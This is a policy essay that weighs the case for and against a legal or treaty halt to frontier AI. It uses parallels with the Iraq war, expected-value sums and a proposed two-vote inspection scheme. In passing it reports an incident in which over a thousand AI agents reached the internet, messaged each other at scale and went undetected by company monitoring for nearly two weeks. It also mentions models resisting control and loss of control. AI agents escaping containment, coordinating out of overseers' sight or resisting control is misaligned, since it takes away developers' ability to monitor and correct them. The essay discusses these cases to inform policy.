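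In *Lessons from the Iraq War for AI policy* (2025), Buck Shlegeris, who works on AI safety at Redwood Research, describes how an alarming event can change policy. A faction of Republicans had argued since 1997 for removing Saddam Hussein, and had still not won the argument when al-Qaeda attacked in 2001. Iraq had no part in the attacks, but the shock made the faction's general outlook seem right, and it came to dominate policy.

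Shlegeris expects that an AI disaster far short of extinction could similarly make extreme measures possible, even ones that have little to do with the disaster. For example, a terrorist attack using AI might empower people who mainly fear an AI takeover, and they might then choose bad policies or carry out good ones badly. The essay does not argue against a halt, and Shlegeris says he is not an expert on the war. But opponents of a halt can use the essay to build a serious case made up of five charges.

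#### A worst case drives the choice

The case for a halt, like Cheney's, starts from the worst outcome, and extinction can make any sacrifice look small. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, the sponsors warn that bioweapons could kill tens of millions of people, but they don't estimate how likely this is or how much their pause would reduce that likelihood. Biddle complains that accounts of how a language model could end humanity remain vague.

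Supporters of a halt answer that they are not treating a tiny chance as a certainty, because many informed people put the risk at several percent or more. But even someone who believes the risk is 10% still has to explain how much of it a particular halt would remove.

#### The window is always closing

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The laboratories did not pause, models became far more capable, and no catastrophe followed. Opponents of a halt can reasonably question further claims that this is the last chance to act.

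The absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence, though, because those who signed in 2023 may have feared models that nobody has built yet. The window for a halt could also be closing without having closed, since more companies depend on frontier AI than in 2023 and a halt would now cost more. Supporters could answer the charge by saying in advance what would make a halt impossible, such as the publication of a dangerous model's weights, and roughly when they expect it to happen.

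People who want to press ahead also appeal to urgency. The title of wolajacy's post calls this "the best chance to jump we'll ever have", and Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Anyone who distrusts such appeals from one side should also distrust them from the other.

#### Private evidence taken on trust

Most of the evidence about frontier models belongs to the companies that build them. An announcement from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders cites a case in which more than 1,000 OpenAI agents found a way onto the internet and exchanged tens of thousands of messages. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover this. The announcement quotes three of the most sinister-sounding messages, including "We should obey collective", but three messages out of tens of thousands are weak evidence of what the agents were doing. The delay in discovery is better evidence,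 because it concerns the company's monitoring and requires no guessing about motives.

Fortune reports that several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path. These employees may know things that outsiders do not, but a reader cannot tell how much of Scholz's judgement comes from private evidence and how much from public arguments.

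The parallel with Iraq is incomplete because the government that held the evidence in 2002 wanted the war, whereas AI companies would lose money from a halt and have a reason to play down their failures. Their admissions of failure are therefore more credible, although talk of danger can also make their products seem powerful. Congress could also require audits before deciding whether to halt development.

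#### A shock empowers people with a prior agenda

The bill's timing fits Shlegeris's account. In March 2026 Sanders announced a moratorium on new AI data centres, and in June he proposed a tax on the stock of the largest AI companies. The break-in at Hugging Face became public in July, and the superintelligence bill followed in September.

Someone who held a view before an alarming event may have seen the danger early, but the event supports the view only if such an event is more likely when the view is true than when it is false. The attacks of 2001 were no more likely if Iraq had nuclear weapons than if it did not, so they should not have changed anyone's estimate of the chance that it did. The 2026 intrusions, by contrast, were failures of the companies and models that the bill covers. They strongly support better containment and monitoring, but give less support to a permanent ban on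 superintelligence.

Readers commenting on Shlegeris's essay point out that governments in a crisis use plans that already exist. Fifteen of the 19 September 11 hijackers were Saudi citizens, but nobody had a plan for attacking Saudi Arabia. People who fear an excessive response to an AI disaster should therefore have a narrower response ready.

The other is about support for the war, which faded slowly, partly because its supporters had so many different reasons for it. When no weapons were found, many of them argued instead that the war would spread democracy or frighten America's enemies. Sanders worries about AI causing a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, but also about democracy, the financial system and the power of "oligarchs". These may all be real problems, but evidence that models were controllable would address only some of them, so a pause justified by all of them might continue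 after the main justification had gone.

#### Costs and exit left vague

The sponsors' announcement and summary contain no estimate of the pause's cost or length. The Bush administration was similarly vague about the cost of the Iraq war. The 2025 signatories' exit conditions are also vague, since "broad scientific consensus" could mean agreement among 60% of specialists or 95%.

This charge is correct about the best-known proposals, but not about halts in general. Lifland's plan includes a condition for resuming. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends a pause by a single company that would end if others did not follow. During the pause, the company would move staff to safety work and products, so it would not have to dismiss them.

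### Resilience instead of a halt

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan want societies to prepare for powerful AI by reforming their institutions and becoming more resilient to harm. They call resilience the most neglected part of the defence against AI's risks. They expect AI to transform society, but only as fast as people and organisations change. They think many AI executives ignore this limit by assuming that superintelligence will overcome every obstacle. In their view, some of the industry's strongest critics make the same assumption when they treat slowing AI down as the main way to stay safe.

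Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but they object to preserving the status quo for its own sake. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available whatever any one company does. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) makes the related argument that a country's gains from AI will depend on how much remains after accidents, misuse and disruption.

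Resilience measures need very little evidence to justify them. If a government pays hospitals to keep paper records and spare systems, the hospitals will be better prepared for a power cut even if no AI attack ever comes. The measures don't require any foreign government's agreement, and they would work against an attacker using an already published model.

However, organisations that are slow to adopt AI may be equally slow to adopt defences, and an attacker needs to find only one hospital or power company that has not prepared. Resilience also depends on people surviving the first attack, so it does little to prevent extinction if an AI system could defeat all the defences at once. A halt could give slow institutions time to prepare, so resilience could be built during a halt as well as instead of one.

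Faster drug testing, one of the reforms Kapoor and colleagues propose, would make a halt to AI development more harmful, because the halt would then delay more treatments.

### Motivated belief on both sides

Critics of AI alarm often point out that campaigners, politicians and even companies gain from it. People also have motives for dismissing the danger. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that AI was more like electricity or the internet than a separate species. A response, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, suggests that their essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true, and the response's author admits to wanting that too.

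Some motives are financial. Investors would lose money in a halt, and Decker's post carried an advertisement for a sponsor, Mechanize, though Decker promises that the sponsorship did not affect the post's views. Other motives are psychological. In 1962 American analysts could not believe that Khrushchev would make such a large mistake, and it may be just as hard to believe that familiar companies are building something deadly.

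Someone's motive for making an argument justifies checking it, but not rejecting it. A fair check applies the same standard to arguments for and against a halt. Someone who rejects forecasts of extinction as guesswork should also reject a confident prediction that a pause would cause an AI winter or let China win the AI race, unless better evidence supports it. Likewise, someone who accepts an expert survey's 5% chance of extinction should give similar weight to experts who expect a halt to backfire.

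### How a halt differs from a preventive war

| Question | Preventive war | Halt to frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who bears the harm? | Mostly people in the country attacked | Mostly companies, investors and people who would have benefited from AI |
| Can outsiders inspect the evidence first? | Rarely, because it would expose spies and methods | Yes, if a law gives auditors access |
| Can the government reverse the act? | It can stop fighting but cannot undo the deaths | Largely, though lost investment and delayed treatments may last |
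| Must others join? | No, a strong state can attack alone | Yes, unless the halt is shorter than the country's lead |

The first three differences all support a lower evidence threshold for a halt. The government that orders a halt has to answer to many of the people the halt harms, because they can vote. People in poorer countries who lose access to medical advances cannot vote there, so this protection is incomplete.

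A halt needs other governments to join, which makes it less likely to happen and less likely to work. But this also forces supporters to persuade governments that have their own experts and different interests. Dipert wanted a state planning a preventive war to treat failure to persuade other governments as evidence against its case. A treaty has this check built in because it requires other governments to agree.

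### Two halts, step by step

Suppose the harm is extinction through loss of control over AI, and the action is a ban on training runs above a certain size. In the unilateral version, the United States bans these runs at its own companies. In the international version, the United States and China both ban them and let inspectors verify compliance.

Halting development by law or treaty does not fail the tests for a just war in the way an air strike does, because Congress has the authority to pass the law and a treaty rests on consent. But the government still has to show that a less burdensome measure would not be enough. It could start with the kill-switch bill and outside audits. It would also need a definition of advanced AI that excludes ordinary products.

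The probability of the danger is the same for both halts, but they differ in how much of it they would remove. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) distinguishes three things that make AI development safer: progress in safety methods, the ability to evaluate risk, and the ability to restrain development. A temporary halt provides only restraint, so if researchers learn nothing during it, the danger returns when it ends.

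Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. If so, a unilateral halt can't make the risk that small on its own, and its value depends mainly on whether it leads to an international deal.

An invented example shows how much the exit condition matters. Extinction is a loss of 100. A verified deal would cost 2 and remove 40% of the danger. An American pause has a 25% chance of leading to that deal. If it doesn't, a conditional pause ends after six months, having cost 0.5 and raised the danger by 5% because the United States lost some of its lead. An open-ended pause continues, lets less careful developers take over and raises the danger by 20%. The average reductions are

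0.25 × 0.40 − 0.75 × 0.05 = 0.0625 for the conditional pause, and

0.25 × 0.40 − 0.75 × 0.20 = −0.05 for the open-ended one.

| Halt | Average change in the danger | Expected cost | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral, open-ended | 5% higher | More than 1 | None |
| Unilateral, conditional | 6.25% lower | 1 | 16% |
| Verified international | 40% lower | 2 | 5% |

The expected cost of the conditional pause includes a 25% chance of paying for the deal. With these figures, neither median forecast of extinction from the 2022 tournament (0.38% from superforecasters and 3% from experts) justifies even the verified halt. If the costs were a tenth as large, as Grace might argue, the break-even probability would fall to 1.6% for the conditional pause and 0.5% for the verified halt. The experts' forecast would then justify both, but the superforecasters' forecast would still justify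 neither.

The example attributes the whole chance of a deal to the pause, but there may already have been a 20% chance that China would agree without one. Negotiating while development continued would then reduce the danger by 8% on average, more than the 6.25% from pausing first. To do better, the pause would have to raise the chance of a deal from 20% to at least 29%. Lifland expects a pause to show China that the United States is serious. It could also make a deal less likely, because China would already have what it wanted from the talks. Nobody has good evidence on which effect is more likely.

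Leaders of AI companies have also made their support conditional. A bill from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as saying he would support a pause if other countries and companies also paused. It quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as being "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did. On 30 November Amodei called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. If every developer waits for the others, none will stop, even if all would prefer a general halt.

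A conditional pause is one way to make the first offer, but it is hard to carry out. Irving points out that a company would have to decide from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals were really following, and companies seldom act on such evidence. The blogger Scott Alexander has criticized the simpler strategy of stopping unilaterally and raising awareness, but he still supports campaigning for a global pause, as Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*.

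Governments could split the decision into two votes. Before the Iraq war, France wanted the Security Council to vote once to send inspectors back and again, after their search, on whether to use force. The United States got a single ambiguous resolution, and Congress had authorised the war before the inspectors arrived. For AI, the first vote could fund inspection equipment, require audits and open talks. Only a second vote, after the results came in, could start a halt. The law passed in the first vote should set the date of the second, so that opponents could not delay it indefinitely.

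The second vote would also need to set triggers for starting and ending the halt. The halt might begin once inspectors could reliably detect large training runs and an agreed test showed that models had become dangerous. It might end after two years unless both governments renewed it, or sooner if either side cheated on a large scale. An automatic end would largely answer the objection that halts tend to become permanent.

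### Findings that should change minds

| Question | Should move opponents towards a halt | Should move supporters away from one |
|---|---|---|
| Can inspectors find secret training runs? | They find nearly all the runs that organisers hide in a trial | They miss most of them |
| Can AI do open-ended research? | Expert reviewers accept its papers about as often as people's | Several new generations of models still fail |
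| Do models resist control in ordinary use? | Auditors find repeated cases that nobody prompted | A search that reliably catches planted cases finds no real ones |
| Would a pause produce better safety methods? | Researchers make rapid progress using existing models | They can learn little without training larger ones |
| Would China join? | It accepts inspections on condition that the United States does too | It refuses all inspections and speeds up |

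Some of these findings bear on how dangerous AI is, and others on whether a halt would work. An opponent of a halt who became convinced that AI was dangerous could still reject a unilateral one if China refused to join. If inspectors turned out to miss most secret training runs, a supporter could still want much tighter security at American laboratories.

The inspection trial would be a sensible first step, because it is cheap and both sides should care about the result. Two friendly governments could each hide a few training runs on their own territory and let the other's inspectors look for them. They should agree beforehand what detection rate is good enough, so that neither side can change the standard after seeing the result.
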